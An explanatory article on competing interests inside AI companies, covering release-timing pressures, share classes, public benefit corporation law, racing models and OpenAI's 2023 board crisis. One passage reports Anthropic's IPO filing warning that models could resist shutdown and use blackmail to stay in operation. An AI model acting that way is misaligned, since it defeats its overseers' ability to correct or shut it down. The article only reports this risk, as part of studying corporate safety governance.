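# Competing interests inside AI companies: investors, employees, regulators and safety teams

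## Who has a stake in an AI company, and what does each party want?

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems claim a purpose beyond making money. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, commits in its corporate charter to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A safety goal here means whatever a company says it wants to achieve or avoid. The company's funders, staff, suppliers and regulators may all share the goal and still disagree about what to give up for it. Stakeholder misalignment is a conflict between the interests of these parties.

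### One release decision

Suppose a company has trained a new model that has passed every test company policy requires. The safety team, whose job is to study, test or limit the risks of the company's models, has seen some results it cannot explain and asks for two more months. A rival plans to release a comparable model in three weeks.

Most investors will want the release, because they bought shares expecting growth, and growth in this business depends on having a good recent model. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue (roughly, recent sales projected over a full year) was $50 billion, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. People familiar with the matter attributed much of the shortfall to the lackluster debut of its GPT-6.2 model, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which carries a Wall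 Street Journal report. Over two months, a shortfall of that size comes to about $2 billion. This is at best a rough guide to what a delay would cost, because GPT-6.2 was disappointing rather than late. Investors' shares can also keep rising if the model sells, while their losses are limited to what they put in, so other people would bear the rest if it did terrible damage.

Founders and executives often own many shares too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had about 245 million at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, worth some $20 billion at the price of the company's stock market listing in November. But executives are also publicly identified with the product, and they usually decide when to release it. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems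 are safe, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported. The prospectus investors had read three weeks earlier was less emphatic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a critic's close reading of that document, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did.

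An engineer who has spent a year on the model wants it released, and the sales staff may have promised it to customers. Other employees joined for the mission and will side with the safety team. The safety team's main advantage in the argument is that it has seen the odd test results, which few other employees have. It also has to protect its credibility, because if it takes the two months and finds nothing, the next request will be harder to make.

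Cloud and chip partners sell the company its computing power and want it to keep buying. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion by the end of the decade, and Oracle and Nvidia rely on it as a major customer. Suppliers with signed contracts have a lot to lose if a customer runs short of money, but a two-month delay probably matters little to them.

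Regulators have reason to favor the extra testing, since they earn nothing from the sale and will get some of the blame if things go wrong. But they work for governments that also want jobs, tax revenue and a lead over foreign rivals, and they may not know that the question has come up. The public includes both the customer who would get a better tool two months sooner and the hospital that a criminal could attack with the model's help, but nobody consults either of them.

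This story contains two different problems. The unexplained results may be a sign of AI misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that its makers did not intend. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that Anthropic had warned investors that models could "resist shutdown" and even use "blackmail" to stay in operation. The quarrel over the two months is stakeholder misalignment, a conflict among people. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, a company whose owners and staff agree on everything may still build a system that does something none of them wanted. The two are connected because the parties to the company decide how long anyone gets to look for faults in the model.

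### What each party has at stake, and what it can do

Several of the powers in the table below come from a survey of corporate AI governance summarized in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. The survey also covers competitors, industry bodies, nonprofit organizations and the media, which mostly work by putting pressure on the parties in the table.

| Party | Can gain | Can lose | Knows | Can do |
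|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | A rising share price | What they put in | The accounts, and what executives tell them | Fund or refuse to fund, vote if their shares carry votes, sell, sue |
| Founders and executives | Wealth, control, credit for the product | Their posts and reputations | Nearly everything, though test results often reach them at second hand | Set the release date and budgets, hire and dismiss |
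| Directors, and any charity or trust that appoints them | Progress on the mission; for some, money | Reputation; for a charity that owns shares, their value | What management reports and what they think to ask | Refuse approval, replace the chief executive; the charity or trust can replace directors |
| Ordinary employees | Pay, shares, a career | The job, and the value of unsold shares | Their own part of the work | Quit, petition, speak out |
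| Safety teams | The same, plus a safer model | The same, plus access and influence | The test results | Advise and warn; refuse approval only where company rules let them |
| Cloud and chip partners | Orders, and gains on any shares they own | A very large customer | How much computing the company buys | Supply or hold back computing, set terms, invest |
| Regulators | Harm avoided, public trust | Credibility, if they act too late or without cause | What the law makes companies disclose | Investigate, fine, sue, attach conditions to a restructuring |
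| The public | Useful products, scientific and medical progress | Jobs, security, at worst lives | What companies publish and journalists find out | Buy or refuse to buy, vote in elections, campaign, sue over harm |

The safety team knows the most about the danger but may have no vote on the release. The largest investor may have a lot of influence without knowing that a test went badly.

Interests also differ within each group. Safety researchers are employees, and employees of these companies commonly own shares in them, so a researcher who asks for a delay may be acting against her own financial interest. Investors differ in what else they own. Railpen, which manages the pensions of British railway workers, describes itself as a long-term "universal owner" with a duty to act on AI risks that could affect the economy for decades. A fund invested across nearly the whole economy has reason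 to fear a disaster at one company, because its other holdings would lose value. Railpen's description is a statement of principle and doesn't show that it has asked any AI developer to hold back a model.

The partners have the most complicated interests. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI when OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. A year later, Microsoft joined Alphabet, Nvidia and three other chip companies in a $26 billion private purchase of Anthropic shares. Alphabet owns Google, whose Gemini models compete with Claude. A single company can therefore be a supplier, shareholder and rival at once, and outsiders can't easily guess which of these interests would decide its view of a two-month delay.

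### OpenAI and Anthropic

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019, to raise money, it added a "capped-profit" arm, which limited what investors could earn. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive in 2023, but he returned within days. Since a recapitalization in October 2025 replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares, a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled the business, OpenAI Group. The Foundation then owned 26% of the business, while current and former employees and investors other than Microsoft together owned 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Altman reportedly took no shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. In December 2026, OpenAI was seeking to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, less than it had hoped for in September, and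 had postponed its stock market listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

Seven people founded Anthropic in 2021, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, its president. No charity controls it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

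### Shares, votes and the chance to sell

A share usually carries two kinds of rights. Economic rights entitle the holder to part of the profits and of the company's value, while voting rights let the holder choose directors or decide certain matters. In a simple company, someone who owns 10% of the value also has 10% of the votes, but a company can separate the two rights almost completely, as Anthropic has. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have the same economic rights but no votes in ordinary matters. The trust elects its directors through Class T stock, which has no economic rights. The founders hold a single Class F share through a company of their own. It also has no economic rights, but it carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including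 the election of the remaining directors. Employees other than the founders get Class E stock, which carries votes on only a few matters and has no economic rights.

An investor in Anthropic can own a valuable share of the company and have almost no say in when a model is released. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports the company's own warning that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders. The arrangement equally protects the people in charge from shareholders who want a model released early and those who want it held back, so whether one likes it depends on whom one trusts with the decision.

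Nonprofit control also separates money from votes. A charity appoints and can remove the directors of a business, whatever share of the business it owns. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI Group's equity but appoints all of its directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring. The committee could order the two months of testing in the example above. However, how effective this control is depends on the independence of the people who exercise it, and the campaign points out that nearly the same people sit on both boards.

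Employees care less about votes than about when they can sell their shares. Shares in a private company don't trade on an exchange, so an engineer may be worth millions and still have trouble buying a house. Employees usually sell through a tender offer, a sale to investors that the company arranges, typically at one price, within a fixed period and up to a limit for each person. A delay or scandal just before the sale can cost them money, so even cautious employees have a reason to want to avoid controversy in the weeks before it. After the company lists, employees can sell on the open market, subject to lock-ups, which are agreements that stop insiders from selling at first. Anthropic's lock-ups last up to 180 days for most existing holders and up to a year for the founders, though The Tech Portal reports that other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day.

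### What directors owe, and who can hold them to it

Directors run a company on behalf of others, and their main legal duties are to inform themselves and to put the company's interests before their own. Anthropic and many other American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under that state's law, directors of an ordinary corporation may consider employees, customers or the public only so far as this serves the shareholders' financial interests, as Cooley's *Court holds Revlon duties don't apply to PBC in change of control* (2026) explains. Even so, a board could approve the two months of testing on the ground that a dangerous release would ruin the company.

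OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies with a public purpose in their charters. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the directors of a PBC must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit. The statute does not rank or weight these interests. Under its safe harbor, directors satisfy their duties to the company and its shareholders if their decision is informed and disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Very few decisions fail that last test. The law would therefore protect a PBC board that weighed the matter properly, whether it released a model tomorrow or held it for two months.

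In July 2026, a Delaware court ruled for the first time on how the duty of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance interests applies to a sale of control. The case, *Drakes Landing*, concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students and was running out of cash. Its board accepted a rescue that let two lenders convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round, and raise their stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other shareholders sued, complaining that the board had not looked hard enough for a better deal. Directors of an ordinary corporation who sell control must try to get the best price reasonably available. The judge held that this rule cannot apply to a PBC, whose directors have other interests to balance, and dismissed the suit. He left open whether courts might review such sales under some stricter test of reasonableness.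 The ruling allows a PBC's board to turn down the highest bidder for the sake of its mission, but does not require it to. MPower's directors were also trying to keep a lender solvent, which is very different from withholding a profitable AI model.

Some investors may dislike this freedom. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's PBC status could lead them to discount the stock. The shares later opened at $111.50, against an offer price of $83. That does not look like a heavy discount, although nobody can know how investors would have priced an ordinary corporation with the same business.

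The weak point of the PBC is enforcement. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, and 2% of that is $22 billion, but since the listing any holder or group with $2 million of stock has been able to meet the threshold. OpenAI is still private, so its threshold is about $25 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft easily meet it, but an employee with a few million dollars in shares would have to join with many other shareholders. Any shareholder who sues must also overcome the safe harbor.

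The public has no such claim. The statute expressly provides that directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit. A PBC has to report on its progress only every two years, and only to its shareholders, unless its charter or bylaws require more. People who fear or suffer harm have to rely on other law. A coalition of advocacy organizations is trying this against Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm, according to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*.

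A charity gives the public a stronger representative, because state attorneys general supervise charities. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI before they agreed not to oppose its restructuring. One concession requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, which goes well beyond Delaware's balancing duty. If the Foundation's directors let a dangerous release through for commercial reasons, the attorneys general could in principle step in. In *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, Frazier (2025) doubts that state officials have the resources or the political will for such work, and would prefer a federal charter for the leading developers. At Anthropic, private parties hold the corresponding power. Its lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit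 Trust* (2023) that the trust agreement allowed the company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of its shareholders to enforce the trust.

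## How can competing interests lead a company away from its safety goals?

A company can drift from its safety goals even if no one in it rejects them. In the release decision described above, the engineer, the investor and the chief executive all had ordinary reasons to hurry. Economists studied most of those reasons long before companies sold chatbots, and their models help in judging how strong a pressure must be to outweigh a safety goal.

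### Acting on someone else's behalf

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) is the best-known account of conflict inside firms. It defines an agency relationship as a contract in which one person, the principal, engages another, the agent, to act on the principal's behalf and make some of the decisions. The classic example is shareholders and the managers of their company. If both pursue their own interests, managers will sometimes put theirs ahead of the shareholders'. Shareholders can pay for monitoring, which includes budgets, rules and pay schemes as well as observation. Managers can pay for bonding, meaning guarantees that they won't harm the shareholders' interests. Some bad decisions will still get through, and the harm they do to shareholders is called the residual loss. Agency costs are the sum of spending on monitoring, spending on bonding and the residual loss.

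At an AI company, an outside audit of a new model is a form of monitoring. A published promise to run certain tests before every release works as a bond if breaking it would hurt the company. The residual loss, which remains despite both, would include a release that the principal would have stopped after seeing the test results.

Agency theory explains why managers depart from their principal's instructions, but in a company with a mission, it's hard to say who the principal is. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, point out that OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from investors who want profit, then let self-appointed people decide how much of that profit to give up for humanity's sake. They consider the tension potentially unmanageable. These investors would see an executive who holds back a profitable model as departing from their instructions,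 but a charity that controls the company might see the same executive as the only one doing the job properly.

Jensen and Meckling also warn against talking about a company as if it were a person. They write that "the firm is not an individual" and compare its behavior to that of a market, where the outcome emerges from many people's conflicting aims. Saying that a company values safety is therefore shorthand at best. A safety goal in a charter affects a release only if someone with power over the release cares about the goal or would suffer for ignoring it.

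### Effort moves to what someone measures

Managers usually have several tasks, and their employers can measure some much better than others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing and teach whatever was on the test instead.

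In the model, a worker divides effort among tasks and earns a fixed sum plus a rate for each measured result. The worker values this contract at the expected wage, minus the personal cost of the effort and a premium for bearing risk, since errors in measurement make pay uncertain. With one measured result, the premium is ½rα²σ², where r is the worker's dislike of risk, α is the rate of pay and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. Doubling the rate quadruples the premium, which is one reason to keep bonuses small.

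When a worker has several tasks, Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly assume that the burden of the work depends only on total effort, so higher pay for one task draws attention away from the others. The harder those other tasks are to measure, the weaker the bonus on the measurable one should be. Sometimes the best contract is a flat wage, even if the employer can measure one task well and the worker responds strongly to bonuses.

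An AI company can count its revenue every day, but not the accidents that its testing prevented. Paying employees partly in shares probably strengthens the pull toward revenue, because investors react to sales figures and mostly can't see the risk in an unreleased model. Paying only a fixed salary would weaken that pull, but a company that needs scarce researchers will find it hard to stop offering shares.

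Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two other remedies. An employer can put the measurable tasks in one job and the unmeasurable ones in another, with strong bonuses only in the first. A separate safety team on a fixed salary would fit this advice, although separation helps less when the two jobs conflict, as when product and safety staff want to use the same weeks before a launch for different work. An employer can also use restrictions instead of bonuses. If a company forbids release before certain tests are complete, it doesn't have to measure how careful its staff have been.

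Paying employees to raise a safety score may help, but it also gives them a reason to raise the score without making the model safer. Test scores can create the same incentive for teachers. In 1989, a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Similarly, a team with a bonus for a better safety score could train the model on material close to the test questions and neglect less familiar dangers.

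### Harm that falls on outsiders

Even a company with perfectly loyal managers has too little reason to prevent damage it won't pay for.

Suppose that delaying a model's release by two months would cost a company $4 billion and cut the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. The accident would do $500 billion of harm, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, its entire value. The delay would therefore save the company an expected $1 billion (1% of $100 billion) and society as a whole an expected $5 billion (1% of $500 billion). After the $4 billion cost, waiting would leave society $1 billion better off but the company $3 billion worse off, so the company releases the model without delay.

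Two changes, made one at a time, reverse the decision:

| Situation | Delay costs the company | Delay saves the company | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $4 billion | $1 billion | Release |
| The company must pay for all the harm | $4 billion | $5 billion | Wait |
| Rivals also wait | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | Wait |

In the first row, better evidence about the benefit of waiting would not change the financial case. Even if the safety team proved that the delay would remove the risk entirely, the delay would save the company only $2 billion, which is less than it would cost.

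The company would still choose release unless liability raised its possible loss above $400 billion. A company worth $100 billion can't pay that much, even if a court orders it to, so full liability would require insurance or some other source of money.

The third row depends on what the rivals would do if the company stopped waiting. The $0.5 billion figure comes from comparing everyone waiting with everyone releasing. If the rivals would wait regardless, the company could release alone and take their customers, which might be worth far more than $1 billion. Each company therefore needs some assurance that the others will also release if it does, or a rule that binds them all.

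The arithmetic leaves out a lot. It assumes that everyone knows and agrees on the probabilities, and it counts a 1% chance of losing $100 billion as a $1 billion loss, although directors may fear ruin more than that. It treats the company's lost $4 billion as society's loss, when some of the money would go to rivals, whose models might be just as dangerous. But it also omits what customers lose by waiting for a useful product, as well as effects on reputation.

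The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales think that many shareholders care about other people, but don't expect them to stop companies from harming others for profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains their reasoning. Suppose a bidder offers a good price for a company's shares and plans to raise profits by polluting. A small shareholder knows that her few shares won't decide the outcome, feels little responsibility for it and takes the money. Directors who want to keep their jobs will then pollute before a bidder can take over and dismiss them. Hart and Zingales call this tendency "amoral drift".

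Hart and Zingales's account fits a listed company with scattered shareholders better than it fits Anthropic, where the founders' voting majority is an obstacle to a takeover bid. But they also argue that preventing harm is often cheaper than cleaning it up afterwards, and that regulators can't put a correct price on every harm. Both points apply easily to AI, because only the developer can hold back a model before anyone has misused it.

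### Racing

The difference between $4 billion and $0.5 billion in the example came entirely from rivals. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of this pressure at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

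A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its system works, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that skill counts for much more than corner-cutting.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, where μ is the importance of skill. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to the team, where e is the level of enmity between teams. But with n teams, it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it now runs an extra risk of disaster of ε. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. No team can then do better by changing only its own safety level,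 which economists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), so it rises with more teams and more enmity, and falls as skill becomes more important.

The precautions a team takes depend on what it knows about the other teams' capability. A team that knows only its own capability takes fewer precautions the weaker it is, because taking risks gives it the best chance of winning. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an 80% chance of disaster. The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas when μ = 1.

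| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts for real companies. In this model, ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge, which weighs against asking AI companies to publish more about their progress. However, Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy also makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements. Adding teams usually increases the danger. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because a larger field then makes it less likely that a weak team wins by taking more risks.

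In the model, every team loses everything in a disaster, so none can shift the harm to outsiders, yet teams still cut corners. Liability alone may therefore not deter companies when competition is intense enough. In the earlier example, a company liable for the full $500 billion would go ahead with the release if a delay cost it $6 billion.

The model has limits, some of which the paper lists. Enmity is the same between all teams, and no team reacts to events during the race. The model also has a single race with one winner, whereas AI companies release model after model and share a market. Under the formula c − s, safety always slows a team down. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter suggested that developers may need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. If so, safety work slows developers less than the model implies.

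The paper contains no evidence from real companies. An early example that fits its argument is Google's announcement, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, that it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) cites this as a sign of commercial pressure. The example shows that a rival's release can change how much risk a company accepts, but it doesn't show that the new level was too high.

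### Dependence on people who can leave

Someone with no vote or seat on the board can still get their way by threatening to take away something the company needs. This idea is central to resource dependence theory, which Pfeffer and Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They asked Israeli managers how much return they would give up to invest in an area the government wanted to develop. The more a firm sold to the government, the more its managers were willing to give up. Among American defense contractors, the firms that depended most on government business gave more positive replies to women seeking jobs, at a time when the government was pressing contractors to hire women.

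Both results are correlations, and firms that already shared the government's aims may have found it easier to win its business. But in both cases, dependence was associated with a public goal. Needing someone else's money doesn't automatically make a company less careful, because the effect depends on who has the money and what they want.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the most important competing interests in AI companies belong to "superstakeholders", meaning staff, suppliers and others with a large stake in a company's future profits. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against shareholders' votes but left themselves open to pressure from researchers they couldn't replace and technology companies whose computing they needed. Its main evidence is that pressure from Microsoft and OpenAI's staff brought Altman back to the company in 2023. One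 episode can't establish a general tendency, and people may back a chief executive for reasons other than money. But it does show that formal control over a company can give little power if the people the company needs are prepared to leave.

Employees can also threaten to leave to push a company toward safety. Schuett and colleagues suggest that staff could do this if a company violates its ethical principles, and mention reports that disagreement over OpenAI's commercial strategy led key employees to leave and start Anthropic.

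### Why a nonprofit might be more trustworthy

If profit creates many of these pressures, limiting who can receive it seems sensible. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann made the classic argument for this in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), which Hwang and Lund (2025) summarize in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*. In hospitals, nursing homes and education, customers often can't judge what they are buying, a problem Hansmann called contract failure. For example, a family choosing a nursing home can't watch the night staff. A nonprofit can't distribute its profits to the people who control it, so its managers gain less by secretly cutting quality, and customers have a reason to trust it.

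Customers seem unable to check some of the risks of AI for themselves. A bank can check whether a model summarizes contracts correctly, but it has no good way to check whether the model would help someone design a weapon. A developer's safety claims would be easier to believe if its managers couldn't profit from hiding the danger.

Other scholars doubt the argument even in its original setting. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory (2026)*, an article in the American Business Law Journal, finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy and rejects the usual comparison between what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain by cheating. Hwang and Lund object that contract failure can't explain why nonprofit-controlled businesses also succeed in beer and furniture, where customers can judge quality for themselves.

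AI raises two further difficulties for Hansmann's argument. The argument concerns customers who can't judge what they pay for, but the victims of an AI accident may never have bought anything. And when a nonprofit controls a business with shares, the employees and investors who own some of those shares can profit from the business, even though the nonprofit itself still can't distribute profits.

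Hwang and Lund explain such businesses' success differently. They argue that a purpose can partly replace shareholders' monitoring, because it gives managers a goal, motivates employees and gives others a standard to hold managers to. Their view conflicts with the Harvard chapter's more pessimistic view of employees. How well employees check managers depends largely on why they joined and how much they now own. An engineer who joined for the mission may be a good check in the first year but a weaker one by the fifth, when they own several million dollars in shares.

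### When safety sells

Hwang and Lund's argument also supports the best reply to the points above, that safety can pay for itself. A company known for being careful may win customers that a reckless one can't, particularly businesses whose lawyers have to approve the purchase. It may also attract researchers who would refuse to work elsewhere. In the numerical example, if a record of careful releases brought in more than $3 billion of extra business, the company would wait even without a change in the law or its rivals' plans.

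Commercial interests most plausibly support safety when buyers can notice a safety failure and would be harmed by it. A hospital that buys a model cares a great deal whether the model leaks patient records. It will notice leaks, complain and perhaps move to a competitor, so the developer has a commercial reason to prevent them. The hospital has much less reason to pay extra for a lower chance that a stranger uses the same model to attack a different hospital.

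Safety is hardest to sell when accidents are rare. If each release has a 2% chance of disaster, about 98 out of 100 releases will pass without one, compared with 99 if the chance is 1%. A customer looking at a few years of releases couldn't tell the careful company from the careless one, so the careful company would have trouble charging more for its extra safety. Outside tests could help by giving buyers evidence beyond a clean record. Companies may also share a reputation, so an accident at one could frighten customers away from all of them, and a careful company would lose some of the benefit of its safety spending.

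Recruitment may be the most reliable part of the argument, because researchers can see much more than customers can. A company that ignores its own test results risks losing researchers who are expensive to replace and may start a competitor. This restrains the company only while enough researchers care more about the results than about their shares. Hwang and Lund say that success in their broad sense is difficult to quantify, and they rely partly on anecdotal evidence, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

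### Incentives or an honest disagreement?

When a company releases a model over its safety team's objections, the reason may be a sincere disagreement about risk rather than money. Suppose the executives in the example believe that two more months would cut the risk only from 2% to 1.9%. By their estimate, the delay would save society $0.5 billion and cost $4 billion, so even a company liable for all the harm should release. An outsider couldn't tell from the press release whether the executives acted on that belief or for money.

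The most useful evidence would come from cases where a company's financial incentives changed but the facts about its model stayed the same. If executives dropped a planned delay after a rival announced a release date, and no new test results had arrived, competition is the likely explanation. If they kept to their schedule despite a rival's delay and changed it only when new results arrived, a real disagreement about risk becomes more plausible. A single case would prove little, because executives can also learn about risk from a rival's release, for example that similar models have caused no trouble.

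Comparing people who have seen the same results but have different stakes, such as employees with large shareholdings and outside testers with none, could help show whether those stakes influence estimates of risk. If estimates fall steadily as shareholdings rise, that suggests an influence but is not conclusive, because people who worry more about AI may choose to become testers. A change in one person's estimate after she receives or sells shares would be better evidence.

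Written estimates from before the decision would be even better evidence. If an executive had accepted the safety team's estimates of 2% and 1%, and a memo then compared the lost revenue with only the company's own losses, a disagreement about risk could not explain the release. If the memo contained reasons for a lower estimate, and the same executive had accepted costly delays when earlier tests looked bad, the charge of greed would be much weaker.

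A financial interest can also shape a sincere belief. Someone with $20 million in shares may judge arguments for delaying a release more harshly than arguments for going ahead, and end up sincerely convinced that the risk is small. A better test of bias than her sincerity is her record on short-term predictions, such as how many serious faults users will find in the first month. If she keeps guessing too low, and colleagues without shares don't, her shares may well be affecting her judgment.

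## Why could OpenAI's nonprofit board not make its dismissal of Sam Altman last?

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The directors had the legal power to do it, and no investor could overrule them. By 22 November, Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

Much of the evidence about those days comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's shift toward a for-profit structure. A jury decided the case in OpenAI's favor, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The witnesses spoke under oath, but several had something at stake. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, still owned part of the company when he testified and thought it was probably paying his lawyers.

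### A charity in charge of a business

OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit partly because they didn't want Google to build powerful AI first. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes an early email in which Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He suggested a project whose technology would belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit".

OpenAI's 2018 Charter states that the company's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under the Charter, OpenAI would stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

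In Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, teams have less reason to cut corners on safety when enmity between them is low, and the clause promised low enmity. But OpenAI itself would judge which rivals were careful enough and how close they were, so leaders who wanted to keep competing could usually find a reason to. Index.vn reports that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer mention stepping aside.

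By 2019, OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. It moved most of its employees into a new company, OpenAI LP, whose investors and staff could earn returns up to a cap. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission (OpenAI, 2019).

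### How the cap worked

First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and any return above that would go to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could therefore get back no more than $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have been worth $3 billion, the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion, but if it would have been worth $800 million, the investor would keep all of it.

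TechCrunch suggested at the time that a cap of 10 or 20 times would have allowed huge returns without making profits look practically unlimited. OpenAI said its higher cap suited the risks of the first round, and that it expected to offer later investors a lower one.

OpenAI negotiated a separate profit cap with each investor, so the limit of 100 times the investment never applied to everyone. Microsoft was not part of the first round (Fortune, 2019). According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits" by then. The post also mentions press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025.

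Evidence from the trial fits both reports. In January 2023, Microsoft's president sent its board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion, about seven times its total investment of $13 billion. According to GeekWire, a footnote showed a 20% annual increase from 2025. If the $92 billion was Microsoft's cap, as the matching increase suggests, it would have passed $190 billion after four annual increases and $560 billion after ten, so it might never have taken effect. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, answered that the return could just as easily have been zero, and that the investments "worked out well because we took the risk". OpenAI abolished the caps in its 2025 restructuring.

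OpenAI gave a safety reason as well as a charitable one for the cap on investors' returns. It wrote that limiting returns would reduce the company's incentive to pursue unlimited profit and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. But a cap only weakens that incentive for investors who expect to reach it. In November 2023, investors were preparing to buy OpenAI shares at a valuation of $86 billion, less than Microsoft alone hoped to earn, so Microsoft still had nearly as much to gain from OpenAI's growth as an ordinary shareholder would.

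### The case against Altman

In 2019 the nonprofit's board had eight members. By November 2023, departures had reduced it to six. Altman, Sutskever and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, served alongside three people who didn't work for the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Under the bylaws, a majority could remove a director without warning or a formal meeting.

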